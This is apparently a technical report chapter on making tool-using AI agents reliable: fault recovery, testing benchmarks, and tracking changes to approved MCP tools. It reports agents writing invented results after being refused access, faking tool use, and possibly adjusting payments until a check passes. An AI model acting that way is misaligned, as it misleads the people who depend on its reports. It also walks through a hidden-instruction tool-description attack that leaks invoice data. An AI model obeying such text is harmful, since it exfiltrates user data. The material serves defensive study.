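Stopping prevents further damage but doesn't reverse the steps already taken. Suppose the faulty converter has made the agent underpay two invoices, the second because the agent reused a wrong rate saved in its notes. The company could recover as follows:

1. Suspend payments and disconnect the converter.
2. Delete the saved rate, so that the agent doesn't use it again.
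3. Find every payment that used the converter or the saved rate, and mark those invoices as partly paid.
4. Pay the missing 381.82 and 954.55 dollars as new payments with new keys.

The last two steps are compensating actions, which offset an earlier action that can't be undone. Underpayments are relatively easy to correct this way, but correcting an overpayment requires the supplier to return the money. Li counts a double charge as a duplicate even if the agent later refunds it, because the customer was still charged twice.

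Several research systems, including SagaLLM and Atomix, manage an agent's steps as transactions, so software can cancel or compensate for earlier steps if a later one fails. Another, AgentRewind, restores the agent's context and files to an earlier state but treats calls to outside services as irreversible. The invoice agent should therefore make all its checks before it pays. Step 3 also requires a log of which tool results each payment relied on.

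### How often agents recover

*When Tools Fail* (Zhu, Ma and colleagues, 2026) presents ToolMaze, a benchmark with 400 tasks and 270 simulated tools. Each task is run once without a fault and four times with one. The fault is either explicit (the call visibly fails) or implicit (the call appears to succeed but returns a bad result, such as a negative number of items in stock). It is also either transient, so that a retry can succeed, or permanent. If a permanent fault leaves no other way to reach the goal, stopping counts as recovery.

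The table gives the average share of faults from which nine models recovered when their prompt warned them that tools could fail.

| | Explicit | Implicit |
|---|---|---|
| Transient | 81% | 28% |
| Permanent | 38% | 18% |

With the warning, Gemini 3.1 Pro's completion rate on tasks with a transient quiet failure rose from 6.75% to 43.25%, and Claude Sonnet 4.6's rose from 5.75% to 27.75%. Both rates were still well below the roughly 70% or more that the models achieved when there were no faults. The warning also described recovery strategies, so it gave the models more help than a simple instruction to check each result, which made no measurable difference in Kraishan's experiment.

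Larger models weren't much better at recovering. Among six open-weight models, a tenfold increase in size was associated with a gain of about 18 percentage points on tasks without faults but only about 5 points in recovery. Six models are too few to establish a general rule, but operators shouldn't assume that improvement on ordinary tasks brings an equal improvement in handling failures.

### Errors among parallel calls

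Recovery is harder when an agent makes several calls at once. If the invoice agent converts five invoices in parallel and one conversion fails, it should hold back only the payment that depends on that conversion. If it repeated all five payments after the other four had gone through, it would pay those four suppliers twice.

*ParaRecover* (Guan, Yin and Shen, 2026) tested agents' recovery on 10,626 partly completed tasks covering 14 types of error. The agent had to find the error, work out which later steps it affected and revise the plan. The error came from the latest round of calls in the easier cases and had already spread through several rounds in the harder ones.

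Every model eventually completed about 89% or more of the tasks, but none reached an average score of 70 out of 100 for how it completed them. Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest, averaging 69 on the easier cases and 67 on the harder ones. Models were generally better at finding errors than at revising the plan without unnecessary steps.

Redundant calls were the hardest errors to diagnose for the two models that Guan and colleagues examined in detail. On the easier cases, DeepSeek-V4-flash scored 69 for diagnosing them, compared with 84 for wrong parameter values. A redundant call usually produces no error message, and the task may still succeed. But a redundant call by the invoice agent could pay an invoice twice.

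The tools were simulated, and another model gave most of the scores. Its scores exactly matched human scores about 81% of the time, so small score differences between models are weak evidence that one is better.

### The same error in different places

Even when an agent receives a clear error message, its response may depend on where the message appears in the context. Woo and colleagues tested this on 13 open models with 3 to 70 billion parameters. In their first study, five of six models retried a call after a temporary error at most 37% of the time, although retrying was the right response.

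The researchers wrote a note that restated the failed call and its error, and added one sentence of advice. For a temporary error, for example, the advice was that retrying the same call should succeed. They then compared five versions of the conversation:

- the original, with no advice;
- the advice added to the end of the tool's error message;
- the failed call and error removed, with the note added to the user's earlier message;
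- the failed call and error kept, with the note in a new user message after them;
- the failed call and error removed, with the note in a new user message.

Restating the error in a note and adding advice to it each improved the next action in five of the six models in the first study. But putting the note in the user's earlier message caused a serious problem for Llama models. Llama 3.3 70B correctly stopped after 95% of permanent errors in the original conversation, but after only 2% when the researchers removed the failed call and added the note to the user's earlier message. It stopped every time when they kept the failed call and put the note in a new message. For other models, the placement made little difference on average.

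Woo and colleagues built the version that keeps the call and uses a new message into an inference engine, the program that runs a model. This built-in version had to detect and classify errors by itself. On ToolMaze's explicit errors, it raised the success rate by 14.2 percentage points for models with 7–8 billion parameters and by 10.5 points for models with 32–70 billion. Most of the gain came from temporary errors, on which Qwen3-8B's success rate, for instance, rose from 3% to 43%. For permanent errors, a run counted as a success if the model stopped, even though the task remained unfinished.

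The program gave the right advice for only 29.8% of ToolMaze's explicit errors, the wrong advice for 3.9% and none for the rest. An alternative that was given the exact type of each fault did 16.8 points better for one group of models and 18.5 points better for the other. Tool developers could therefore help by stating in each error message whether a retry is safe.

The program made no measurable difference on Loud/Quiet, Kraishan's set of 24 tasks with explicit errors and silently corrupted values. The changes were −1.1 and +0.5 points, counting only the explicit errors. One reason may be that the score depends on the final state after a long task, which one better decision may not change. The program also gave no advice when a tool was missing, because it classified that error as ambiguous.

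In a small test, a data service refused a coding agent access. With the program, the agent stopped and reported the problem in all 12 runs. Without it, the agent reported the problem in 67% of runs using Qwen3-8B and 50% using Qwen3-32B, and in many of the other runs it wrote a file of invented results.

This method is risky with third-party tools because it copies the tool's error text into a user message, which models tend to give more authority than a tool result. A malicious developer could put an instruction in that text. An operator could reduce this risk by using fixed wording for each type of error instead of copying the tool's text. Woo and colleagues did not test this attack or measure whether the advice to retry caused duplicate actions.

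### Keeping or removing failed attempts

Developers disagree about whether failed calls should stay in the context. Yichao Ji, in an article about building the agent Manus, argues for keeping them so that the model can see what failed and avoid repeating it. Leaving the history unchanged also allows earlier computation to be reused. Anthropic, however, offers a feature that clears old tool results to save space. The experiments on self-conditioning give another reason to remove failed calls, since a history full of mistakes can make further mistakes more likely.

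Woo and colleagues summarise experiments with very small models that support parts of both positions. Keeping a record of the failed call raised the probability of repeating it from 0.06 to 0.54, but replacing the raw error with a clear description removed 76% of that effect. Starting again without any record led to the most repetition, perhaps because the model faced the same situation as before. Repeating a call makes sense after a temporary outage but not when the call contained a bad argument, so neither policy is best for every error.

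For the larger models that Woo and colleagues tested, keeping or removing the failed call made little difference on artificial tasks, as long as the note came in a new message. On 30 failure points from real coding sessions, Qwen3.6-27B took the right action more often when the failed call was kept (57.8% against 45.6%). The difference was not statistically significant for Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, the only other model in this test.

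A reasonable default is to keep the failed call, with a clear note, in the record the agent uses for its next decision. A program can shorten that record later, but the company must keep a complete log of payment attempts elsewhere. If a timed-out payment disappears from both, the agent may treat the invoice as new.

### Training models to recover

Most training examples for tool use come from tasks in which every tool worked. Vuddanti and colleagues therefore added failures to existing records and had GPT-5 write suitable recoveries, producing more than 50,000 examples. They trained four open models on these examples by adjusting a small set of added weights. Their system, PALADIN, also has a collection of more than 55 typical failures, each with a recommended response. When a tool fails, PALADIN finds the most similar failure in the collection and follows the recommended response.

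On its own benchmark, PALADIN raised the recovery rate of Gemma 3 12B from 23.75% without special training to 89.68% (the abstract also gives 89.86%). A stronger baseline, in which a second model reviewed each call and chose from prepared recovery actions, reached 76.34%. Without its collection of typical failures, PALADIN reached 61.4%, so much of its gain came from looking up answers in that collection.

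GPT-5 wrote the recoveries, simulated the tools and graded the results, so part of the gain may come from matching GPT-5's preferences. The researchers also report high recovery rates on new kinds of errors, but for all four models these rates are the same as those on the main benchmark after rounding, so it is unclear whether they come from a separate test.

Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Tool Use via FISSION-GRPO*, had models practise on their own mistakes. Their starting point was GRPO, a training method in which a model attempts the same task several times. Each attempt receives a reward R, and the method compares it with the group's average μ and standard deviation σ:

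A = (R − μ) / (σ + ε)

Here ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. Training makes attempts with a positive A more likely and those with a negative A less likely. If all attempts fail equally badly, A is zero for each and the model learns nothing.

Fission-GRPO takes a failed attempt, adds an error message and has the model try several times to continue from there. Some of these attempts usually succeed, so the model can learn from the difference between them and the ones that fail. A second model writes most of the error messages. It knows the correct call but has instructions not to reveal it.

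On a benchmark of multi-turn tool use, Qwen3-8B scored 28.75% before training, 42.75% after ordinary GRPO and 46.75% after Fission-GRPO. Fission-GRPO also raised the error recovery rate by 5.7 percentage points over GRPO. It kept its lead when both methods had the same number of training updates, so extra computation doesn't explain the result. When every mistake received the same error message, Fission-GRPO scored 44.00%, which suggests that most of the gain depended on specific feedback.

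This gain is smaller than PALADIN's, but the comparison is fairer because both versions were trained to use tools. The largest model had only 8 billion parameters, so the results may not apply to leading models. An operator who uses a commercial model usually can't retrain it this way, so they have to rely on better error messages, safe retries and outside checks.

### Recovery from quiet failures

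Most of these improvements concern failures that produce a visible error. Fission-GRPO gives the model an error message in every recovery exercise, PALADIN looks up a response after detecting a runtime error, and the program by Woo and colleagues searches tool results for signs of an error. None of them would start a recovery when the converter returns a wrong but ordinary-looking amount, such as 1,818.18 dollars.

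The monitors built by Panthi and Abdelfattah can flag some failures that might otherwise go unnoticed. When a result breaks a learned rule, the monitor attaches a note that names the rule and lists tools that might help.

On difficult ToolMaze tasks with quiet failures, these notes raised the completion rate of four models from 10.9% to 28.1%. In a separate test, a warning without the list of tools did no better than no warning, and restoring the list added 11.4 points. Lacking an alternative tool may therefore hinder an agent as much as failing to notice an error.

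The notes helped less when agents could finish despite the fault. In a simulated shop, they raised DeepSeek V4 Flash's completion rate from 12% to 40% when an order had an impossible status, but left it at 70% when the payment total was wrong. The monitor detected about 46% of faults based on real incidents, and the notes made no difference to completion on those faults. When the researchers could trace a corrupted value, it spread to later steps in about one in five runs, and about two thirds of those runs still counted as successful.

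The invoice company could attach a similar note when the converter's implied rate differs from the official one. The note should include both rates and name the tool that supplies official rates, since a retry would not help. The agent might still ignore the note. Even with notes, the models in ToolMaze failed 230 of 320 tasks. The payment tool should therefore refuse the payment until the amount agrees with the official rate or an employee approves it.

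## Testing the agent and its tools together

A company can test the converter, the payment tool and the model separately and still miss problems that appear only when they work together. Suppose the payment tool correctly rejects an amount that doesn't match the official exchange rate. The agent might report the rejection to an employee, or it might keep changing the amount until the tool accepts it. Testing the payment tool alone would not show which the agent does.

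*MCP-Atlas* (Bandi, Dumitru et al., 2026) tested 20 models on 1,000 tasks that required real MCP servers. An automated diagnosis of about 6,900 failures attributed 36.7% to errors in tool calls, such as a wrong parameter or a missing call. In the other 63.3%, the agent misunderstood the task, stopped too early or misused the tools' output. Checking only the tool calls would miss most of these failures.

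### The same tasks with and without faults

Fault injection means causing a chosen failure on purpose to see how a system copes. Many faults are too rare or too unsafe to wait for in a live system, as *When Messages Go Wrong* (2026) points out. For an agent with tools, a test can work like this:

1. The operator chooses a fixed set of tasks and writes down the correct final state for each, such as one payment of 2,200 dollars to the right account.
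2. The agent does every task several times with all its tools working. This measures its ordinary failure rate and how much its results vary.
3. The operator puts a program between the agent and its tools that passes everything on unchanged, and repeats the runs to confirm that the program itself has no effect.
4. The program then causes one kind of fault at a time, and the operator compares the results with the fault-free runs of the same tasks.

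In *ReliabilityBench*, Gupta (2026) used this approach without the third step on 20 tasks in scheduling, travel, customer support and online shopping. A program judged each run by the final state of the simulated system, for example whether the right passenger had a confirmed booking. To compare types of fault, Gupta ran the tasks 80 times with each type, affecting roughly one tool call in six.

| Fault | Successful runs out of 80 |
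|---|---|
| Timeouts | 79 |
| Incomplete responses | 78 |
| A mixture of faults | 77 |
| Refusals because of too many requests | 75 |

Gupta concludes that rate-limit errors do the most harm. But if they were no worse than timeouts, a gap this large between the two would still appear by chance about one time in five. Paraphrasing the requests and adding distractions had a clearer effect, reducing Gemini 2.0 Flash's successes from 155 of 160 runs to 141 of 160. Gupta also advises readers to expect 70–80% success in production from an agent that scores 90% on a benchmark, but a test of two older models on 20 simple tasks can't support such a general rule.

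Iannillo, Owotogbe and colleagues (2026) based the mixture of faults in *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults* on problems reported in 1,774 open-source MCP projects. They ran 25 tasks on real servers with two open models and three agent frameworks, for a total of 1,350 runs, including control runs with an inactive program. Faults lowered the average task-completion score, assigned by a language model, from 8.08 to 3.23 out of 10. Yet 88–97% of the runs with faults still finished, depending on the model and framework, so an operator who counted only crashes and timeouts would have missed most of the damage.

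Part of this drop was probably unavoidable. About two thirds of the faults in the mixture were permanent error messages, and an agent may have no way to finish a task if the tool it needs never works. Iannillo and colleagues call the mixture a stress test, because people are more likely to report persistent faults than brief ones. The larger model did not keep a larger share of its fault-free score than the smaller one, though the margin of error was wide. This is similar to the weak effect of model size in ToolMaze.

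Some good scores were misleading too. In one unit-conversion task, the agent calculated every conversion from memory without evidence from the tool, but the judge still gave it 9.8 out of 10 for fulfilling the task. A test of the invoice agent should therefore check both the amount paid and the log for a call to the converter.

AWS's *AGENTREL06-BP03 Regularly test degraded system performance* recommends running such tests at least monthly, with written criteria for how far performance may fall and how quickly the system must recover. The invoice company would need a test bank account for this, since a fault during a real payment could cost it money.

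### Faults in the model's replies

Like the tools, the model can fail, particularly if the operator reaches it over the internet. AgentChaos, a testing kit from 2026, alters the replies that an agent receives from its model. It can introduce six basic faults: errors, timeouts, empty replies, replies cut off partway, garbled characters and the wrong format. Each can affect the model's text or its tool calls, and can occur once, on every call, at random or on the first three calls. These combinations and some special cases make 65 settings.

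The measure is the drop in success rate when a fault is present. The table shows the average drop, in percentage points, for four agent systems on HumanEval, a set of programming problems.

| Model | MapCoder | MAD | EvoMAC | AutoGen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 48.6 | 24.2 | 18.5 | 19.4 |
| GPT-5.2 | 49.3 | 18.3 | 23.5 | 21.4 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 46.5 | 17.7 | 19.9 | 15.4 |
| Seed-1.8 | 46.8 | 19.1 | 20.6 | 20.0 |

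MapCoder passes work in a fixed order from planner to coder to debugger, so a later stage may build on a damaged plan. In the table, MapCoder lost the most with every model, while EvoMAC lost the least with Claude and the second most with the other three models. These results don't support the claim on the project's website, AgentChaos' *Evaluate agent robustness before deployment*, that the systems rank in the same order with every model.

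In the AgentChaos tests, model replies cut off partway did the most harm. An agent typically retries after a server error, but it may treat a partial reply as a complete one. The tests don't show how an agent handles a bad third-party tool, because AgentChaos doesn't alter tool results. An operator who wants to cover both has to inject faults into the model's replies and into the tool results.

### Success in every run

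An agent that completes a task once may fail it the next time, even if all its tools work. Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024), in *τ-bench*, introduced a measure of this called pass^k, the probability that an agent succeeds in all of k independent runs of the same task, averaged over the tasks. If an agent succeeds in c of n runs, the estimate for that task is:

pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k)

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs from n. With six successes in eight runs, pass^2 is 15/28, or 54%. Pass@k instead measures the chance of at least one success in k runs, and for the same results pass@2 is 96%. Pass@k is useful when someone can pick the best of several attempts, but not for tasks such as paying an invoice, where a company can't make several payments and keep only the best one.

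GPT-4o succeeded in about 61% of single runs on τ-bench's retail tasks, but its pass^8, the chance of succeeding in all eight runs of the same task, was only about 25%. If every task had been equally hard, pass^8 would have been 0.61⁸, or about 2%, so the agent must have been reliable on some tasks and unreliable on others. An operator can use the results for individual tasks to decide which kinds of work to give the agent.

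Sierra, the company behind τ-bench, has extended it twice. In June 2025, τ²-bench added tasks in which the user also has to act, and in March 2026, τ³-bench added voice calls and customer support for a bank. Sierra's *𝜏³-Bench* announcement also describes corrections to the older tasks. In the banking tasks, the agent must find the right rules among 698 documents before it changes any records. The best model at the time, GPT-5.2, completed about 25% of these tasks, and only 40% when given exactly the documents it needed.

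Scores on the banking tasks have since roughly doubled. Qwen3.8 Max leads Artificial Analysis' *𝜏³-Banking* leaderboard with 51.3%, followed closely by Grok 4.6 and Muse Spark 1.3. On the easier airline tasks, the best score in OpenRouter's *τ²-Bench* runs on 20 November 2026 was GPT-5.1's 80.0%. OpenRouter uses the test to compare companies that host models, so its ranking is a poor guide to which model is most capable.

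A high success rate does not guarantee consistency. On CAR-bench's *Dev Set Leaderboard*, GPT-5.2 does slightly better than Claude Opus 4.6 in single runs (68% against 67%) but worse at succeeding three times in a row (53% against 58%). Princeton HAL's *τ-bench (airline, clean)*, which drops 24 of the 50 original airline tasks because they had flaws, scores accuracy and consistency separately, so an agent that fails the same tasks every time can still be consistent. One agent with 78.5% accuracy scores 0.50 for consistent outcomes, while another with 32.1% accuracy scores 0.69.

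### How many runs are enough

If an agent's true failure rate is p, the probability that it has no failures in n independent runs is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that is still compatible with a perfect test at 95% confidence, set this probability to 5%:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For 150 runs, p is 0.0198, or about 2%. A quick approximation of p is 3/n. The last column applies the limit to a company that pays 50 invoices a day.

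| Runs without a failure | Failure rate could still be | Wrong payments at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% | about 5 a day |
| 150 | 2.0% | 1 a day |
| 300 | 1.0% | 1 every two days |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1 every 20 days |

A single failure in 150 runs would raise the limit to about 3.1%. Comparing two failure rates takes more runs. An operator needs about 435 independent runs with a fault and as many without it to have an 80% chance of detecting that the fault raises the failure rate from 5% to 10%, at the usual 5% significance level. Running the same tasks with and without the fault and comparing the results in pairs can reduce this number.

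The calculation assumes that the runs are independent and resemble the agent's real work. Running ten invoices 15 times each gives much less information about other invoices than running 150 different ones. Also, if the converter fails on only one day in a hundred, a company that does all its testing on one day has a 99% chance of missing the problem.

Fault injection makes rare failures easier to study, because the tester doesn't have to wait for them. Suppose the converter's logs show that it returns a wrong amount in one call out of 1,000, and that 30 of 100 test runs with an injected wrong amount end in a wrong payment. The estimated risk per payment is:

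0.001 × 0.30 = 0.0003

That is about one wrong payment every 67 days. Without fault injection, the company would need about 10,000 perfect runs to show that the risk was no higher than this. The estimate is only as accurate as the figure for how often the converter fails, which has to come from outside the test. It also assumes that the injected errors resemble the real ones.

None of these calculations gives an upper limit on the risk from a malicious tool. An attacker does not choose cases at random, so a malicious currency converter could give correct amounts in all 150 runs and alter only conversions above 100,000 euros. Tests such as MCPTox measure resistance to a particular list of attacks, and defences tested only on fixed attacks often do worse against attackers who adapt. The company therefore has to keep its limits on accounts and payment amounts even after a test with no errors.

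### Simulated, live and recorded tools

Running thousands of tests with real tools can be expensive or dangerous. ToolEmu (2023) instead used a language model to imitate the tools and tested what harm an agent might do by misusing them. This lets a developer test an agent with a dangerous tool without building the tool. Anwar and colleagues (2024) warned that such simulations may not behave enough like real tools. For instance, a model imitating a bank might accept a payment that the real bank would reject.

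The tools in τ-bench are ordinary programs that act on a small database, so the same call always has the same effect. This makes scoring reliable, but the tools have only the behaviour that their programmers foresaw. *LiveMCPBench* (2025) instead packages 70 real MCP servers with 527 tools so that anyone can run them. It leaves out servers that require an access key, which excludes many services that a business would connect.

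MCP-Atlas comes closer to everyday use, with 36 real servers and 220 tools. Each task gives the agent 6 to 37 tools, but the agent needs only 2 to 8 of them, and the request doesn't name the ones it needs. The servers can return real errors, such as refusing requests when there are too many. The researchers kept the server versions fixed and restarted the servers between evaluation runs, but live data can still change and make scores from different dates harder to compare.

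Muse Spark did best, passing 82.2% of the tasks, followed by Claude Opus 4.7 with 79.1%, though newer models have come out since. A language model checked each answer against a list of facts, and an answer passed if it covered at least 75% of them. An answer with three of four facts right would therefore pass, even if an invoice agent got the supplier, account and currency right but the amount wrong.

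The strongest models failed in different ways. GPT-5.4 stopped too early in 41% of its failures, and Claude Opus 4.6 in 36%. Early stopping made up less than 4% of failures for GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, but they more often combined the results wrongly. An operator who upgrades the model should therefore repeat the whole test, not just the tasks the old model failed.

Replaying recorded results is a compromise between simulated and live tools. In *AgentCheck*, Mazumder and Lia (2026) record every tool result during a normal run, then rerun the agent with one result changed. As long as the agent makes the same calls, it receives the recorded results. If it makes a different call, that call goes to the real tool, so an operator should connect only test accounts.

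The operator can then add a safeguard and repeat the run with the same fault. In ten tests with timeouts, a Llama agent handled three correctly at first and all ten once automatic retries were added. In ten tests with outdated data, it handled only three or four correctly, whichever safeguard the researchers tried.

### Finding the step that caused a failure

When a test fails, somebody has to find out which step went wrong. This can take a long time by hand, because a trajectory may contain hundreds of steps. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (2025) proposes three ways for a language model to search the record:

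- **All at once:** the model reads the complete record and names the agent and step responsible.
- **Step by step:** it reads the record in order and stops at the first step it considers a mistake.
- **By halves:** it decides which half of the record contains the mistake, then divides that half again until one step is left.

The third method needs only six decisions for a record of 64 steps, but one wrong decision sends the search to the wrong place. If each decision were right 90% of the time, all six would be right 53% of the time.

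AgentDebug (2025) also analyses the record of a failed run, and *ProbeAgent* (2026) groups it with methods that locate errors or help the agent correct them. A correction based on the wrong step may leave the real fault in place.

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Agentic Executions Fail*, tested how well language models can diagnose faults. They injected ten types of fault into five applications, removed every trace of the injection from the records and asked models to identify each fault's type and location. DeepSeek-v4-pro identified the type in 24.8% of cases, compared with about 10% for guessing. The highest accuracy was 31% for location and 22% for type and location together.

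A fault-free record of the same task helped models detect some faults. It raised detection of oversized responses by up to 55 percentage points, but models still could not recognise when a safety check had let through a forbidden request. Diagnosis was more accurate in the AgentChaos experiments, at just under 53% for the type of fault and 56% for the step. However, the methods identified only 4.3% of replies cut off partway, the most harmful fault. The two sets of results come from different faults and records, so the difference in accuracy does not show that one method is better.

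Newer work therefore tests explanations by running the agent again. *ProbeAgent* uses its explanation of one failure to design further tests, which can reveal whether the same weakness appears in other tasks. An operator with recorded tool results can run a simpler test by correcting the suspected step, leaving everything else the same and repeating the run. Because agents vary from run to run, the operator needs several runs with the correction and several without it.

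For the underpaid 2,000-euro invoice, the company would replace the converter's 1,818.18 dollars with 2,200. If the agent then pays 2,200 dollars whenever it gets the corrected result and 1,818.18 whenever it gets the original, the converter's result caused the error. This test would not work for the 5,000-euro invoice the next day, because the agent took the rate from its notes instead of calling the converter. To trace that payment to its source, the company has to store a reference to the original tool call with every value the agent saves.

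## Tracking changes to approved tools and withdrawing them

When the company approves the currency converter, it approves the code and the definition as they are on that day. Either can change at any time afterward without any action by the company, so the company needs a way to notice changes and a plan for removing the converter if a change is harmful.

### Why approvals go out of date

A tool can change in several ways:

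- **The developer publishes an update.** It may fix a mistake, introduce one or add something malicious.
- **Somebody else gains control.** OSV's *MAL-2025-190909* (2025) lists three releases of the official MCP server from Postman, a company that makes software for developers, as malicious. They appeared during an outbreak of Shai-Hulud, a worm that steals data and spreads through software packages.
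- **A dependency changes.** Dependencies are the packages of other people's code that a program needs. In September 2025, attackers published malicious versions of 18 packages on npm, the main public registry for JavaScript code. According to Stacklok's *Examining the impact of npm supply chain attacks on MCP*, MCP's official TypeScript kit depended on them indirectly.
- **A remote server changes its answers.** Its developer can alter the code on their own computers without issuing a new version.

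*Same Name, Different Server* compared successive versions of 8,900 servers in the official MCP registry and found that 51.1% had changed their description, packages or internet address. At least half of those servers first changed within a day. In 370 cases, a server kept its name but moved to a different internet address. Most of these moves were probably routine, but neither the registry nor an installed client can distinguish a routine move from a takeover. The study could not count changes to tool definitions because the registry doesn't store them.

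Fixing a tool's version does not guarantee that its responses will stay the same. In *ProbeID*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) repeated the same calls to 59 tools over eleven weeks, and seven tools changed their responses without a change in version number. Three weather tools returned new content, a tool that recommends documentation gradually changed its suggestions, and three others worded their error messages differently after a dependency changed. The researchers found no evidence of malice in any of the seven.

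### The postmark-mcp case

Postmark sends emails for businesses. In September 2025, a developer with no connection to the company copied the code of its MCP server from GitHub and published it on npm as postmark-mcp. According to Koi, the security firm that exposed the package, the first 15 versions worked properly. Version 1.0.16 added one line of code that sent a blind copy of every outgoing email to an address the firm linked to the developer.

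Koi's monitoring software flagged the new version because its behaviour had changed, and the firm's researchers then found the line. The developer deleted the package from npm without answering their questions, but copies that people had already installed kept forwarding emails.

Koi warns that such a tool can be legitimate for months before it becomes malicious, but this one had almost no track record. Snyk's *Malicious MCP Server on npm postmark-mcp Harvests Emails* dates the first version to 15 September and the last, 1.0.18, to 17 September, so the clean versions were the newest for about two days at most. The package had disappeared from npm by 25 September, and OSV published a public warning, *MAL-2025-47604* (2025), the next day.

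The number of victims is unknown. Koi started from 1,500 downloads a week and guessed that 20% were in use, each by a different organisation sending 10 to 50 emails a day. That gives 300 organisations and 3,000 to 15,000 stolen emails a day. The Hacker News (2025) reported only 1,643 downloads in total. The true figures could be much lower, because one organisation can download a package many times and some users may have had only a clean version.

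Checking the publisher would have prevented the theft, because Postmark had never released its server on npm. A check for changes to the definition would not have helped, because Snyk found that the only notable difference between versions 1.0.15 and 1.0.18 was in the code that sends the email. The published code of version 1.0.18 also still gives clients the version number 1.0.0, so a host that relied on this number would not have detected the update.

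### An altered description in an invoice agent

On 30 June, Microsoft (2026) described an attack that changes the text the model reads. The company presents it as a general pattern and names no victim, but reports seeing such techniques used against business agents in 2026.

In the example, a finance team builds an agent to answer questions about supplier invoices. It connects the agent to a list of approved suppliers, to email and to a third-party server that checks bank details. The person responsible for the service approves the server, but nobody does a separate security review. The attack then has four steps:

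1. A developer updates the third-party server. The tool's name and the summary shown to users stay the same, but the description for the model now contains a hidden instruction to include data about unpaid invoices in each check.
2. The agent receives the new description, and its settings don't require anyone to approve it. Microsoft calls this "silent re-trust".
3. An analyst asks a routine question about a supplier, and the agent sends the invoice data along with the call.
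4. The server returns a believable answer and passes the data to the attacker.

The usual alerts may not go off, because the agent used only tools and data it had permission to use. Microsoft recommends reviewing a changed description as strictly as a change to the agent's own system prompt, and naming an owner for every third-party server. Much of its other advice involves security products it sells.

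### Fingerprints and signatures

A host can detect an altered description by storing a hash of the approved one. A hash is a short code calculated from a text, and changing even one character produces a different hash. *ETDI* (2025) explains that ordinary clients miss such changes because they don't recheck the whole definition before each call. If the name and version look the same, the user gets no new request for approval.

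Hosts have made a similar mistake with their own settings. Datadog's *npm supply chain attacks, Amazon Bedrock security, and MCP vulnerabilities* describes how researchers at the security firm Check Point got a user of Cursor to approve a harmless file, then replaced its contents with a malicious command. Cursor accepted the new contents without asking the user again. An approval should therefore apply to exact contents rather than to a name.

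The program mcp-context-protector, described in Trail of Bits' *Model Context Protocol*, adds this check to existing applications. It sits between the host and a server, records the server's definitions on first use and requires manual approval for any change. It also makes control characters visible, so a reviewer can see text that a terminal would hide.

This method, called trust on first use, keeps the first definition the server offers. If the converter's definition was malicious from the start, the program will preserve the malicious version. Reviewers can also miss a series of small edits, which Shen and colleagues list as a way to turn a harmless tool into a harmful one. To catch this, reviewers should compare each update with both the previous definition and the one they originally reviewed.

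*ETDI* proposes that developers sign each version of a tool definition. The client can then verify who issued it and ask for new approval when it changes. As with signed packages, this doesn't protect against a dishonest developer or an attacker who controls the publishing process. In May 2026, the release system of TanStack, a collection of programming libraries, published 84 malicious package versions with valid proof of origin, as Anderson (2026) reports.

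### Pinned servers that still changed

Pinning the version of a local server often fixes only the server's own package and leaves its dependencies free to change. Zorz (2026), in *Your pinned MCP server may not be as pinned as you think*, reports a test by the network-security company Corelight in which a server pinned to a single release ran with 15 different sets of dependencies in five weeks. Of its 69 packages, 23 changed version, including a cryptography library and MCP's own software kit.

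The cause was the launcher, the program that downloads and starts the server. The server's developers had supplied a lock file, which lists the exact version and hash of every dependency. The launcher ignored it and selected dependency versions again whenever it rebuilt the installation, about every two days. A hijacked package may be online for only minutes or hours, so each rebuild is another chance to install one while it is available.

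Corelight then examined 35 servers from two vendors' catalogues and its own lab. For 23 of them, the recommended installation could fetch new dependencies in the same way. This is reason enough for operators to check how their own servers start, although the sample was not random.

Installing from the lock file solved the problem. Corelight froze five servers this way, and their installed packages never changed over 457 starts in two weeks. But frozen code doesn't receive security fixes. When Corelight froze one server, 40 of its packages were already older than the versions the launcher would have chosen that day. James Lagermann, who ran the test, checks his own servers for known vulnerabilities every night and updates any affected ones the next morning.

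Docker uses a similar approach for its catalogue of MCP servers. It pins each server to an exact state of the source code, and two AI agents review each update before a person decides whether to accept it. An operator who relies on the catalogue has fewer updates to review, but depends on the quality of Docker's reviews.

### Remote servers and public logs

None of this can keep a remote server's code from changing. The company can only check what the server sends, and outsiders often cannot see even that. In *Characterizing Network Centralization and Observability in the Remote MCP Ecosystem*, Sohail (2026) tried to connect to 179 remote servers from two directories. Of the 76 that could be reached, 63 (82.9%) required a login before showing their tools. Only seven let a scanner read their tool definitions. The scanner found nothing wrong, but seven servers are too few to judge the rest.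 The age of the data is also uncertain, because the paper dates it to June 2025, when the official registry it sampled had not yet opened.

Requiring a login is good security, but it prevents researchers from watching for altered definitions. Sohail therefore proposes a public log where developers would record every new version of a definition and nobody could delete entries. Web browsers already rely on similar logs for the certificates that identify websites. A client could compare the definition it received with the logged one, which would expose a server that showed one definition to reviewers and another to customers. The log would not show whether a tool's code matched its definition, and nobody has tested the proposal.

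ProbeID instead compares a tool's responses over time. It stores the responses to up to 512 test calls at approval, later repeats a secret random selection of those calls, and rejects the tool if the responses differ too much. For eight altered tools, an exact comparison missed the change in 15.4% of trials with eight calls, 0.6% with 32 and none with 64. Two other altered tools always passed because none of the stored calls reached the part that had changed.

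If a tool gives wrong answers to a share φ of calls, the chance that m random test calls all miss the problem is:

(1 − φ)ᵐ

A converter that falsified 1% of conversions would pass 64 tests about 53% of the time and 300 tests about 5% of the time. The company would also have to compare the answers with official rates, because stored rates would soon be out of date.

Chen and colleagues tested this check with an agent. Altered tools affected 15 of 16 tasks without the check and 9 of 16 with it. Every task counted as a success in both cases, so the agent's success rate did not reflect the wrong values.

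The table applies each safeguard to the two cases above.

| Safeguard | What it can establish | Secret copies in postmark-mcp | Altered description |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hash of the definition | The definition has not changed since approval | Misses them | Catches it |
| Signed definition | The holder of the key issued the definition | Misses them | Catches it if each change needs approval |
| Exact version and lock file | The installed code has not changed | Prevents them if the approved version was clean | Works only for a local server |
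| Public log | Which definitions the developer issued, and when | Misses them | Reveals it to anyone who compares versions |
| Repeated test calls | The answers to those calls have not changed | Misses them | Probably misses it |

An operator who had pinned postmark-mcp to version 1.0.15 would have avoided the theft, but pinning it to version 1.0.16 would have kept the malicious code in place.

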